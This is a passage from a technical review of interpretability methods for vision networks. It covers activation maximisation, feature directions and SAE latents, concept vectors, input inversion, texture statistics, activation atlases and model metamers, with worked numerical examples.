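The weights on the other classes add up to 1 − p(c), which is also the weight on the class itself. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.6 to "beagle" and 0.4 to "basset hound". The gradient of log p(beagle) is then 0.4·(∇z_beagle − ∇z_basset). If brown fur raises both logits equally, its effects cancel and the gradient does not favour adding it. The gradient favours features that distinguish the two breeds, including those that only lower the score for "basset hound".

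The other explanation is that the softmax makes the optimisation harder. The gradient of the probability is p(c)·∇log p(c). With 1,000 equally likely classes, p(c) is 0.001, so the gradient starts 1,000 times smaller than that of the logarithm. Maximising log p(c) removes this factor without changing which image is best.

*Feature Visualization* reports that maximising the logarithm didn't seem better than maximising the raw probability. This counts against the second explanation, at least for the tiny starting gradient. The article used Adam, which adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradient, so a uniformly small gradient should have mattered little anyway. But both the probability and its logarithm flatten out as p(c) approaches 1, while the logit can keep rising. The article gives no measurements, so the question is still open. Zhu and Cangelosi chose logits because of the first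 explanation, but don't report a comparison with probabilities.

*Feature Visualization* adds that a strong generative prior solves the problem, whatever the cause, and makes the probability a well-founded objective.

### From edges to objects in GoogLeNet

Images that maximise single channels of GoogLeNet become more complex with depth. The first layers give edges, and the next give textures such as fur or weave. Later layers give larger patterns, then parts such as eyes and wheels, and finally things that look like whole objects. *Feature Visualization* provides an image for every channel, so readers can look for exceptions as well as the clearest cases.

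The images are good evidence that deeper units respond to more complex patterns, but some of this increase in complexity comes from the architecture. A neuron in the first layer receives input from only a few pixels, so it couldn't respond to a whole dog even if training favoured that. Receptive fields grow with depth, which lets deeper units respond to larger patterns. A unit with a large enough receptive field can detect eyes, but only if it learns to during training. The content of the patterns is therefore better evidence of what the network has learned than their size.

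Zhu and Cangelosi's results from other networks help to separate the two. In MobileNet, the images changed from edges and fine textures in the first few layers to grids, honeycombs and spirals in the middle layers, then to fur, eyes and shapes like flowers or faces. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, every patch can use information from every other patch, so the receptive field covers the whole image from the first layer onwards. The first two layers still gave dots, lines and stripes, and the images became more complex up to the fifth layer. This suggests that growing receptive fields don't fully explain the increase in complexity.

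Some of the fine dots and stripes in the transformer's images may come from the method, though. Zhu and Cangelosi optimised frequencies with random transformations, and when Fel and colleagues tested this combination on vision transformers, it left too much high-frequency energy in the images. This also weakens Zhu and Cangelosi's suggestion that larger networks have more abstract features. Their largest network, with 86 million parameters, was the only transformer among the four, so they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and a visualisation method that works less well on transformers.

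Even a perfect set of images would not show how the layers compute. If maximising a unit in one layer produces an eye and maximising a unit in the next produces a dog's face, that doesn't establish that the face unit uses the eye unit. The face unit might instead get most of its input from units for fur and snouts. To find out, a researcher has to examine the weights that connect the units, or change the eye unit's activation and measure the effect on the face unit.

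The names of the stages also come from people's descriptions of single images, and a single image can be misleading. For example, one channel in a middle layer of GoogLeNet looked like a detector for dogs' heads but turned out to respond to fur.

### Getting more than one image from a unit

Ordinary optimisation usually finds only one strong pattern for a unit, so *Feature Visualization* optimised several images for the same unit at once and added a diversity term that rewards differences between them.

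The measure of difference comes from artistic style transfer, a technique that redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. For each image, the program computes a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels is active at the same positions:

G[k, l] = Σ_(i,j) a[i, j, k] · a[i, j, l]

It then writes each matrix as one long list of numbers and compares the lists by cosine similarity. This is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when the lists are proportional. With a for one image and b for another, the diversity term is the negative sum over all pairs:

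C = −Σ_a Σ_(b≠a) (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

The loop maximises the unit's total activation over all the images plus C times a chosen weight.

The Gram matrix sums over positions, so moving a pattern doesn't make the image count as different. For example, suppose a layer has four positions and two channels, one for fur and one for eyes. In the first image, the fur channel is 1 everywhere and the eye channel is 1 at a single position. The Gram matrix then contains 4 for fur with fur, 1 for eyes with eyes, and 1 in each of the two entries for fur with eyes. If a second image differs only in the position of the eye, its matrix is the same and the similarity is 1. If the second image has the same fur but no eye, the similarity falls to 4/√19, or about 0.92. The diversity term therefore favours removing the eye over moving it, provided that the unit stays active.

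Maximising unit 143 of mixed4a, a channel in the middle layer, ordinarily produced an image with two eyes and edges that curved downwards, as on the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this pattern, and included one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

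In a later layer, the diversity term produced several types of ball from one unit. For this unit and the fur unit, the varied images led to a broader description of one idea. But unit 55 of layer mixed4e produced cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, which no obvious idea covers.

*Feature Visualization* found that the diversity term can add unrelated details, such as eyes, and that the images may not fall into natural categories. The ball images, for example, didn't clearly separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls. The formula also allows an image to lose some activation if it gains enough diversity. Recording each image's activation separately is useful because a detail that appears only in a weakly activating image may have come from the diversity term.

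Researchers have also tried other ways to get variety. Wei and colleagues grouped the activations of training images into clusters and optimised an image for the centre of each cluster. Nguyen and colleagues started optimisation from different kinds of dataset example, with limited success according to *Feature Visualization*. Clusters tend to follow more natural divisions, but they can only represent variation already in the dataset.

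### From single neurons to directions

The unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars raises doubts about whether neurons are the right things to visualise, because a unit's images can all be accurate without showing the same feature.

One possible explanation is that the network spreads each feature over several units. Suppose that two units, before their ReLUs, have the activations

n1 = cat + car, n2 = cat − car

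where "cat" and "car" stand for the amount of evidence for each in the image. Maximising n1 can produce either a cat or a car. But n1 + n2 = 2·cat, so maximising the sum produces only a cat, and maximising n1 − n2 produces only a car. Both features are present in the layer, but neither has a unit of its own.

*Probing the Probes* also outlines the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer may represent more features than it has units. In n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. Even a layer with two units could hold three features, as directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along the other two. The readings identify the active feature correctly as long as the three rarely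 occur together.

Sparse autoencoders look for features of this kind, and a researcher can then maximise an SAE latent instead of a neuron.

Neurons are not arbitrary directions, however. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random directions seemed just as meaningful as single neurons, but a later study by Bau, Zhou and colleagues found that neurons were interpretable more often. In the experience described in *Feature Visualization*, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons. The random directions displayed in the article were chosen by hand, so they show that interpretable ones exist but not how common they are.

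These comparisons don't establish which directions are best, because neurons can do better than random directions and still mix several features. SAE latents aren't always better targets than neurons, either. When Yamauchi and colleagues optimised images with the same prior for both, latents preserved the predicted class far more often than neurons in a vision transformer but slightly less often in a ResNet-50.

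Lucent, a software library for feature visualisation, provides two versions of the direction objective. One applies the direction across the whole layer, and the other at a single position, by default the centre. Channel and neuron objectives differ in the same way.

### Adding and interpolating units

Adding the activations of two units, s1(x) and s2(x) for an image x, gives a joint objective, s1(x) + s2(x), which defines a simple direction. *Feature Visualization* combined a unit for black-and-white images with a unit for mosaics in this way, and the optimised image was a black-and-white mosaic.

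Maximising the sum of two units' activations doesn't guarantee that both units are active. Suppose one image gives activations of 10 and 0, while another gives 4.5 and 4.5. The first has the higher sum, although only the second activates both units. Researchers therefore have to check that both activations are high before treating an image from a joint objective as evidence of an interaction.

Interpolation changes the balance gradually:

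(1 − t)·s1(x) + t·s2(x)

With t = 0, the image maximises only the first unit, and with t = 1 only the second. Images for values in between show how one pattern changes into the other.

Separate optimisation runs would place the patterns in different parts of the image, making the series hard to follow. *Feature Visualization* therefore added a small term to the objective that encourages similar activations in lower layers, and let the images share some of their parameters. These additions make the transition smoother, so a smooth series isn't evidence that the network passes gradually from one feature to the other. *Feature Visualization* also points out that hundreds of directions interact when a network processes an image, whereas an interpolation covers only a few.

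### Concept vectors

*Probing the Probes* (2025) used optimised images to check whether concept activation vectors represent the concepts researchers train them to detect, such as "car".

The experiment covered 148 concepts in a late layer of a ResNet-50. For each concept, a linear classifier learned to separate the activations of 50 images that contained the concept from those of 50 that didn't. The weights of this classifier, scaled to length 1, form the vector v. The loop then maximised

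(f(x) · v) / ‖f(x)‖

where f(x) is the list of activations for image x. Dividing by the length prevents the image from gaining a high score merely by making all its activations large. For v = (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) have a larger dot product with v than (2, 0) does, 3 against 2. After the division, the values are 0.6 and 1, so the objective favours the activations that point along v.

The vector for "car" produced an image with stretches of road and vegetation as well as parts of cars. To see how much such background features matter, the researchers trained a second classifier in three steps:

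1. Run the first classifier on images without the concept, and collect 50 that it wrongly accepts.
2. Train a new classifier to separate these false positives from ordinary negative images.
3. Test both classifiers on the same images, half of which contain the concept.

The second classifier was built without any examples of its concept, but it reached an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.62. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects often found in the same room, had a similarity of only 0.44.

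The researchers then subtracted the original vector's component along the false-positive vector. In the new optimised image for "car", the road and vegetation were much less prominent. This supports the interpretation of the first image, because the subtracted direction was the suspected source of the background. But false positives may also share real features with cars, such as metal surfaces, so the subtraction could discard part of the concept.

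Another way to train a vector is to use masks that show where the object is in each image. The images optimised for these vectors had boats with less water, cars with fewer roads and horses with less grass or hay, which showed that the masks had made the vectors depend less on the background.

Heat maps on real photographs showed that many vectors for "building" responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests that the photograph was taken outdoors. The paper reports that other visualisation methods don't easily detect this dependence. A maximised image can show that a vector responds to roads, but the vector may also respond to background features that the image doesn't show.

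### SAE latents in an image classifier

*SALVE* (2025) applied activation maximisation to SAE latents and then tested whether the classifier used them. It worked mainly with a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct the 512 activations just before the final classification layer by minimising

‖A − Â‖² + λ‖Z‖₁

where A contains the activations, Â their reconstruction and Z the latents. The last term adds up the absolute values of the latents, which pushes most of them towards zero. The encoder has no ReLU, so each latent is simply a weighted sum of activations plus a constant. Maximising a latent here is the same as maximising a direction, and the autoencoder's role is to choose the direction.

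For most classes, one latent was much more active than the others. Optimising the main latent for "golf ball" first produced circles and then objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture.

These latents can be negative, and SALVE selects the main latent for a class by the absolute value of its average. If that average is negative, maximising the latent pushes the image away from the class, so minimising it would be appropriate.

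The picture shows what activates the latent but not whether the classifier relies on it. To test reliance, SALVE changed the weights of the final layer:

w'_ij = w_ij · max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

Here w_ij connects activation j to class i, c_j is the latent's contribution to that activation in the autoencoder's reconstruction, and α is the strength of the edit. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the latent's influence instead of suppressing it.

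One test photograph contained both a church and a golf ball, and the network labelled it "church". Either suppressing the church latent or strengthening the golf ball latent changed the label to "golf ball". Across the test set, suppressing the church latent reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on the other classes.

This is evidence that recognising churches depends on the activations that carry the latent. It is weaker evidence that the latent is a particularly good unit of explanation, because another editing method that doesn't use the autoencoder disabled the class about equally well.

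A second, more informative latent responded to towers, both on churches and on old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it reduced accuracy for petrol pumps but hardly changed it for churches, perhaps because the network can also recognise churches by features such as steeples and stained glass. Even a perfect picture of a tower could not have shown this difference, because the difference depends on how the final layer uses the latent.

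SALVE's setting was favourable because it had few classes and used a layer right before the output, where a feature can closely match a class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, latents were shared among classes more often and edits had larger side effects.

### Regions of a predicted brain

Activation maximisation works on any number with a gradient, including a predicted brain response. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to TRIBE v2, which predicts functional MRI responses at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. TRIBE v2 makes these predictions from the activations of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video.

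Maximising the average prediction for one region tends to raise the predictions for many others, because they are correlated. The study therefore subtracted the average over the rest of the cortex:

mean over the target region − mean over all other points − λ‖S‖²

S contains the strengths of the image's frequencies, and the last term is a mild penalty on large values. The subtraction resembles maximising a class probability, which also depends on the competing classes. For classes, that dependence gave worse images, but here the aim was to find what drives one region more than the others, which the raw objective didn't isolate.

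The study optimised five greyscale images for each of seven regions, using the same settings. For each target region, the table gives the predicted activity for the image that activated it most, and the highest activity that image produced in any other region.

| Target region | Known preference | Optimised images | Target | Highest other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small oriented edges | Dense, small edges and swirls | 0.155 | V2, 0.123 |
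| V2 | Contours and textures | Similar, with more junctions | 0.138 | V1, 0.158 |
| V3 | Contours and textures | Noticeably larger patterns | 0.179 | V4, 0.251 |
| V4 | Curves and parts of shapes | Organised curves, two to three times the scale of V1's patterns | 0.292 | FFA, 0.144 |
| MT (middle temporal area) | Motion | Streaks like a long-exposure photograph | 0.490 | FFA, 0.152 |
| FFA (fusiform face area) | Faces | Eyes, noses and jaws | 0.339 | MT, 0.189 |
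| PPA (parahippocampal place area) | Scenes and buildings | Parallel straight lines | 0.266 | V4, 0.132 |

From V1 to V4, the patterns become larger and more organised, which matches what neuroscientists know about these regions. TRIBE v2 takes its visual input from the same two layers of V-JEPA 2 for every region, so this progression comes from how it combines their features, rather than from layer depth as in GoogLeNet.

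The boundaries between the early regions are blurred. The images for V2 and V3 each activated a neighbouring region more than the target region, although the paper's caption mentions only V3 as an exception. The V2 image produced slightly more predicted activity in V1 than the V1 image did. The objective for V1 also rewarded low activity elsewhere, so this result doesn't mean that its optimisation failed.

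The streaks for MT were unexpected because the optimisation used only still images. People's motion areas also respond to photographs that imply motion, and V-JEPA 2 may have learned similar cues from video. Still images alone can't show whether TRIBE v2's MT predictions depend on real motion or only on such cues. For PPA, the researchers claim only a consistent pattern of straight lines.

The study used a frequency-based image and a mild penalty, with no learned image model that could have added the faces, so the faces must come from TRIBE v2 and V-JEPA 2. All five runs produced facial features, but in the main figure the researchers replaced one of the five results with the clearest face they had obtained.

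The best image had a predicted FFA activity of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a portrait photograph, 0.039 for a line drawing of a face and −0.020 for random noise. The fourfold difference between the best image and the portrait is based on a single photograph, and another portrait might have scored much higher or lower.

High activity also didn't guarantee a clear face. A colour version reached almost the same value, 0.343, but had fine coloured texture over the face, and the greyscale image with the highest activity wasn't clearly the most face-like. The researchers recommend looking at several runs to choose a representative image instead of taking the one with the highest score. They didn't show the images to people in a scanner, so the results describe TRIBE v2's predictions, and the real fusiform face area might respond differently.

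## Reconstructing an input from its activations

Inversion optimises a new image until its activations at a given layer match those of a reference image. The result shows how much information about the reference image the layer retains, whereas activation maximisation shows what a unit responds to.

### The inversion objective

The full objective that Mahendran and Vedaldi proposed in 2014 divides the mismatch by the size of the target:

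x* = arg min ‖Φ(x) − Φ0‖² / ‖Φ0‖² + λR(x)

As before, Φ0 is the list of activations for the reference image and R is the image prior, which here combines the total variation penalty with a limit on pixel values.

Dividing by the target's squared length makes layers easier to compare. Suppose the target activations are (3, 4) and the current ones are (3, 3). The squared distance is 1 and the squared length of the target is 25, so the normalised mismatch is 0.04. In a second layer with activations 100 times larger, both quantities grow by a factor of 10,000 and the mismatch is still 0.04. Without the division, the same λ would smooth the image heavily for the first layer and have almost no effect for the second.

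The optimisation starts from random noise. The result can therefore resemble the reference only because of the target activations, the prior or chance.

### What several reconstructions reveal

Max pooling gives a simple case. Let a layer compute m = max(x1, x2) for two neighbouring pixels, and let the reference be (1, 0), so the target is m = 1. With no prior, the optimisation changes only the larger pixel:

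- From (0.2, 0.1), it ends at (1, 0.1).
- From (0.1, 0.3), it ends at (0.1, 1).

Both results match the target exactly, although the bright pixel is in a different place. So m doesn't record which pixel is bright.

Similarities between the reconstructions are harder to interpret. Both have one dark pixel, but (1, 0.9) would match the target equally well. The dark pixel is left over from the starting values, and m contains no information about it. With real images, the prior similarly makes every reconstruction smooth, whether or not the layer recorded smoothness. Differences between good matches are therefore stronger evidence of what a layer discards than similarities are of what it keeps.

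This reasoning fails if some runs got stuck. In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested for this by running 24 images from 24 random starts each. Except at the strongest setting of the prior, the normalised errors for the same image had a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less, so the runs matched their targets about equally well.

They did use the strongest setting for the deepest layers, where they instead checked whether the network assigned each reconstruction to the same class as its reference. With a suitable prior for each layer, it did so more than 80% of the time in most cases. The remaining errors therefore rarely changed the prediction, though the activations may still have differed.

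### From photographs to scattered parts

The table shows the results for AlexNet in the 2014 experiment, which used 100 photographs from outside the training set. The error is the distance between the reconstruction's activations and the target activations, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two test photographs. For comparison, the input image contains 154,587 numbers.

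| Layer | Activations | Error | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 290,400 | 10.0% | Almost the same as the original |
| Third convolution | 64,896 | 14.4% | Faithful but less sharp |
| Fifth convolution | 43,264 | 25.7% | Still recognisably the same photograph, but fuzzier |
| Second fully connected layer | 4,096 | 17.1% | Similar parts, rearranged and sometimes repeated |
| Class logits | 1,000 | 8.5% | A rough sketch, with some details of the original |

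The layer with the lowest error produces the least faithful picture. It has only 1,000 numbers to match, and many different images match them, so the optimisation can easily find one. The errors also depend on the prior, which was 100 times stronger in the last three rows than in the first. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened it considerably for the deep layers, the activations matched even better, but the images barely resembled natural ones.

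The logits unexpectedly retained detail about the input, even though each logit is supposed to represent only a category. Even an abstract pattern that belonged to none of the network's classes left recognisable traces in them.

The 2016 experiments added two networks. VGG-M resembles AlexNet but has more filters and reduces the image less in its early layers. Its reconstructions were sharper. VGG-VD-16 has many more convolutional layers, with small filters. It lost detail more gradually, and its deep convolutional layers preserved a fox's eyes and nose better than the deep convolutional layers of the other two networks did.

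Repeated reconstructions from VGG-VD-16 show which details are lost. For a photograph of a spoonbill, a wading bird, reconstructions from a late convolutional layer had the legs in different positions, and those from a fully connected layer contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at different places and sizes. A monkey's eye was about 20% larger in a reconstruction than in the original. The network's deepest layers therefore respond almost identically to a photograph and to a scrambled arrangement of its parts.

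Matching only some of the activations shows how information is divided within a layer. AlexNet's early filters form two groups that don't exchange information. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each group separately, the reconstructions from one showed mostly colour and those from the other mostly sharp edges and brightness, although nobody had designed the groups to specialise in this way.

### Training a network to do the inversion

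Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to produce the image directly from the activations. They trained one such inverse network f for each layer of AlexNet, using ImageNet photographs, to minimise

Σ ‖x − f(Φ(x))‖²

The inverse network is trained by comparing pixels, whereas optimisation compares activations. Once trained, the network takes about 5 milliseconds per image, against the 6 seconds that Dosovitskiy and Brox cite for optimisation.

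When several images fit the same activations, the two methods give different results. In the max pooling example, suppose the data contain only (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally often. Both give m = 1. If f always outputs (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 2 half the time, an average of 1. If it outputs (0.5, 0.5), the error is always 0.5. The inverse network therefore learns to output the average of the images that fit the activations, weighted by how common they are, which blurs the details that vary between them.

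The average may not match the activations. Here it gives m = 0.5, although the target was 1. Optimisation would return a single input that matches, but that input, such as (1, 0.1), might never occur in the data.

The trained networks recovered more from the deep layers than optimisation had. Reconstructions from the logits were blurry but preserved colours and the rough positions of large objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi's images from the same layers were sharper, but Dosovitskiy and Brox found that they had lost the colours and positions.

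The loss may come from how optimisation weighs the activations. Suppose a layer has an activation of 10 for an object's shape and 0.1 for its colour. A reconstruction that gets the shape right but leaves the colour activation at zero has a normalised mismatch of only 0.01/100.01, or about 0.0001. A prior can easily outweigh that, and a run may stop long before correcting it. An inverse network can learn to amplify the small activation. If this explanation is right, variation between optimised reconstructions shows which properties of the input have little influence on a layer's activations, but the layer may still contain some information about them.

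Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a photograph of a red apple to make it green or blue. Their inverse network recovered the colour from the logits, which determine the class probabilities. The researchers then reconstructed the images from the five largest logits alone, and from the rest with those five set to zero. The smaller logits mattered more to the reconstructions than the top five. This makes sense if many slightly raised logits can together indicate a colour, even when none of them affects the predicted class.

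An inverse network can also add information that the activations don't contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained other inverse networks on hand-designed descriptors computed from greyscale images. These networks often coloured grass, sky and sea correctly because they had learned what colours such scenes usually have. So green grass in a reconstruction is weak evidence that a layer records colour, while a blue apple is stronger evidence because the network is unlikely to guess that an apple is blue.

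Two further experiments looked at how AlexNet stores the information:

- **Keeping only which units are active.** Dosovitskiy and Brox set every non-zero activation in a layer to the same value. In the first two fully connected layers, this hardly changed the reconstructions, so most of the recoverable information lies in which units are active.
- **Training both networks together.** They also let AlexNet's own weights change to help with reconstruction. The fifth convolutional layer then allowed almost perfect reconstructions. The architecture can therefore preserve much more than it does after training for classification alone.

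Trained inverses also produce images more similar to the original in more recent comparisons. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) inverts the deepest features of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, optimisation scored 0.075 and a trained inverse 0.159. Shu's own method scored 0.417, but it uses the network's derivatives at the original image, which carry information beyond the activations being inverted.

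Such scores depend on how they are measured. For small images enlarged to 224 pixels, the trained inverse scored higher than Shu's method, but Shu's method scored higher when Shu compared the same outputs at their original 32 pixels. Optimisation can also succeed despite a low pixel score, because its purpose is to find images that differ from the reference but have the same activations.

### Matching statistics instead of exact activations

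When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted deep VGG-VD-16 activations for a piece of abstract art, the reconstructions had the same overall texture but different edges and colours at each position. An objective can measure this kind of match directly by comparing statistics of the activations instead of their exact values.

Gatys and colleagues developed this approach to generate textures. They used the Gram matrix G from the diversity term, which records which channels are active together. The objective sums the mismatch over several layers l:

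Σ_l w_l · ‖G_l(x) − G_l(x_texture)‖²

Here w_l is the weight of layer l. Suppose a layer has four positions, a channel for red and a channel for stripes, and all activations are 0 or 1. The first image has red stripes at positions 1 and 2. The second has the same red stripes at positions 3 and 4. The third has plain red at positions 1 and 2 and stripes of another colour at 3 and 4.

| | Red with red | Stripes with stripes | Red with stripes |
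|---|---|---|---|
| Red stripes at 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red stripes at 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red at 1 and 2, stripes at 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first two images have the same Gram matrix, although the squared distance between their activations is 8. Matching Gram matrices therefore constrains which features occur together, but not where they occur. VITAL's method sorts each channel's values separately, so it would not distinguish between any of the three images at this layer.

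Style transfer combines both kinds of matching. The optimised image matches the exact activations of a photograph in a deep layer and the Gram matrices of a painting in shallower layers.

Mahendran and Vedaldi describe this as inversion with the painting's style as the prior. Repeating it with different paintings could produce very different images with nearly the same deep activations, which would show what the deep layer discards. But the statistics from shallow layers add information that the deep layer may have lost, so a convincing texture isn't evidence that the deep layer encoded it.

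### Vision transformers and image–text models

Researchers have applied both kinds of inversion to newer encoders. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used MACO to find images that match a target image's activations in a vision transformer. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) instead trained a reconstruction network, keeping the image encoder fixed.

Models trained to match images with text, such as CLIP, have been harder to invert by optimisation. *Readout Representation* (2025) tried to invert CLIP and DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. It used a Deep Image Prior, in which an untrained network generates the image and the optimisation adjusts that network's weights. The reconstructions from CLIP were unstable and often came out as a uniform colour, regardless of the layer. The more likely cause is that the optimisation failed, because CLIP could hardly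 match photographs with descriptions if its activations encoded only one colour.

The target can also come from text, because CLIP places images and descriptions in the same space. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), optimising an image to match a description produced noise with standard CLIP and meaningful pictures with adversarially trained versions.

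### Activation atlases in pathology

An activation atlas uses inversion to map the activations of a whole dataset. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, built atlases for a vision transformer that classifies microscope images of human tissue. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on many image patches and record the activations at one layer. They used the class token, a list of numbers that the network later uses to classify the whole patch.
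2. Place the patches on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep patches with similar activations close together.
3. Divide the map into a grid, 10 by 10 for the tissue dataset.
4. Average the original activations in each cell.
5. Optimise an image to match each average, and display the images in their grid positions.

Four pathologists then labelled the images, which had no single correct label to compare against. Gustav and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how much the pathologists agreed, where 0 is agreement at chance level and 1 is complete agreement. For nine types of colorectal tissue, kappa was 0.58 for the atlas, 0.75 for real patches and 0.31 for images that maximised a class logit. Agreement may have been higher for the atlas than for the logit-maximising images because the atlas's targets came from real patches instead of an extreme class score.

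Agreement depended heavily on how fine the categories were. It reached 0.82 on an atlas of a few very different cancers, with colon and rectal cancer merged, but only 0.11 on one of eleven separate cancer types. Pathologists also agreed less on real images of the similar cancers. Gustav and colleagues conclude that the overlap in the atlas reflects real similarity between the diseases rather than a fault in the visualisation.

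The parallel supports them, but the method may also have contributed. They optimised frequencies, as *Feature Visualization* did, and this leaves excess fine texture in images from vision transformers. Averaging can also create a target that no real patch produces, especially in a cell that contains two kinds of tissue. After inspecting all 24 layers, they chose layer 14 because it gave coherent regions. Earlier layers separated the tissues poorly, and later ones produced more fragmented maps. The atlas therefore shows how orderly the network's activations can look, and another layer would have given a different impression.

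### Inputs that carry no information

Inversion can also aim for activations of zero. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2024) used this to improve tests of attribution methods, which produce heat maps of the pixels that mattered for a prediction. One common test, Deletion, replaces the highest-rated pixels first and measures how quickly the class score falls.

The replacement, called the baseline, is often black, grey or noise. Networks often predict a class confidently for an image made entirely of such a baseline, even though it looks empty to a person. When Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, their ranking changed with the baseline. A generative model can fill the gap instead, but if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator may replace the snow with more snow.

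Their alternative is an image for which the input to the last layer is as close to zero as possible:

φ* = arg min ‖f(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))‖²

The function f gives the activations a that enter the last layer. That layer computes the logits as W·a + b, where W contains its weights and b its biases. If a is zero, the logits equal b, which is the same for every image. As in MACO, the optimisation changes the phases φ and keeps the magnitudes r fixed. The resulting images differ greatly from one network to another, so each network needs its own baseline.

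Picard and colleagues judged baselines by how far they lowered the logits and by how close the altered images stayed to the training data, measured as the distance to the nearest training image in the network's activations. Their baseline balanced the two better than existing ones did. But the objective favours good results on both measures, because activations near zero bring the logits close to b, and the distance from zero to the nearest training image is at most the length of the shortest activation vector in the training set. Zero is also a less obvious choice in networks with negative activations, where it may be an ordinary middle value rather than the absence of a feature.

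## Inputs a network treats as identical and people do not

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly the same colour. Vision scientists call such lights metamers. The eye reduces the spectrum to the responses of three types of sensor, so any two lights that produce the same three responses look identical.

Suppose a simpler eye has two sensors, and a light has powers p1, p2 and p3 at three wavelengths. One sensor records p1 + p2 and the other records p2 + p3. The lights (1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 2) both give the responses (2, 2), so this eye can't tell them apart. A difference that leaves a system's response unchanged, like the one between these lights, is an invariance of the system.

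A model metamer is an input that produces almost the same activations in a network as a different reference input. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for image and speech networks and asked people what they saw or heard. If a network had the same invariances as human recognition, its metamer of a dog photograph would still look like a dog to people.

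### Making and testing a model metamer

The objective is the normalised mismatch used for inversion, but without an image prior. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record one layer's activations for a natural image or sound.
2. Start from white noise, which doesn't favour any kind of object.
3. Run 24,000 steps of gradient descent to bring the activations close to the recorded ones.
4. Discard the result if the match is poor or the network gives it a different label.
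5. Ask people to identify what remains.

In the third step, many units were stuck at zero and gave no gradient, as in the small example network. Feather and colleagues solved this by treating the slope of the ReLU as 1 everywhere in the layer they were matching.

To pass the fourth step, a metamer had to match its reference better than chance on three measures, judged against a million random pairs of training examples. Two of these were correlations. The other was the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

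10 · log10(Σx² / Σ(x − y)²)

where x is the list of activations for the reference and y the list for the metamer. The fraction is the inverse of the normalised mismatch, so a mismatch of 0.04 corresponds to about 14 decibels.

In these networks, each layer depends only on the ones before it. A close match at one layer therefore carries over to every later layer, while earlier layers can still differ. If people recognise metamers matched at layers up to a certain depth but not those matched at deeper layers, the network's mismatch with human perception arises around that depth.

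Colour metamers look identical, but Feather and colleagues required only that people could name the object or word. People can tell two images apart by any visible difference, even one that doesn't matter for recognition, whereas most of these networks learned only one task.

The metamers were generated without priors because a prior can make an image recognisable even if matching the network's activations doesn't, and the question was whether the network alone has human-like invariances. When Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties were tested on AlexNet, people recognised more of the metamers, though still far fewer than natural images. The penalties also made the activations harder to match. With the strongest smoothing, only 2 of 400 metamers from an early layer passed the checks.

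An unrecognisable metamer is evidence that the network discards something people need for recognition. A recognisable metamer proves much less, because the only metamer of a system that merely copied its input would be the reference itself, which people can recognise.

### Recognition falls with depth

The image experiments used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, clocks and trucks. Participants saw each photograph only once, either in its original form or as a metamer from one layer. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and participants then chose one of 16 icons. They identified roughly 89% or more of the natural images, compared with about 6% expected from guessing.

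Feather and colleagues first tested five standard networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and then five trained on larger datasets. For all ten, people recognised fewer metamers from deeper layers. At the deepest layers, people's accuracy was close to chance and many of the metamers looked like noise. Each network still recognised its own metamers about as well as the original photographs.

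For speech, people listened to a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 words. The input to both networks was a cochleagram, which shows the energy at each frequency over time and imitates processing in the ear. People's recognition again fell sharply for metamers from late layers, which sounded like noise.

Feather and colleagues then tested whether different training or architecture would help the image networks.

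| Change | Effect on people's recognition of the metamers |
|---|---|
| Training without labels | Sometimes better at middle layers, but close to chance at the last |
| Training on restyled images, to reduce reliance on texture | No improvement |
| Adversarial training | Better in every network tested, but still incomplete at late layers |
| Training with random perturbations of the same size | No comparable benefit |
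| Smoothing before each reduction in resolution | Much better at middle layers, with little change at the last |

The training without labels explicitly rewards invariance by teaching a network to give similar activations to different crops of one photograph. The network learns the intended invariances but evidently learns others as well.

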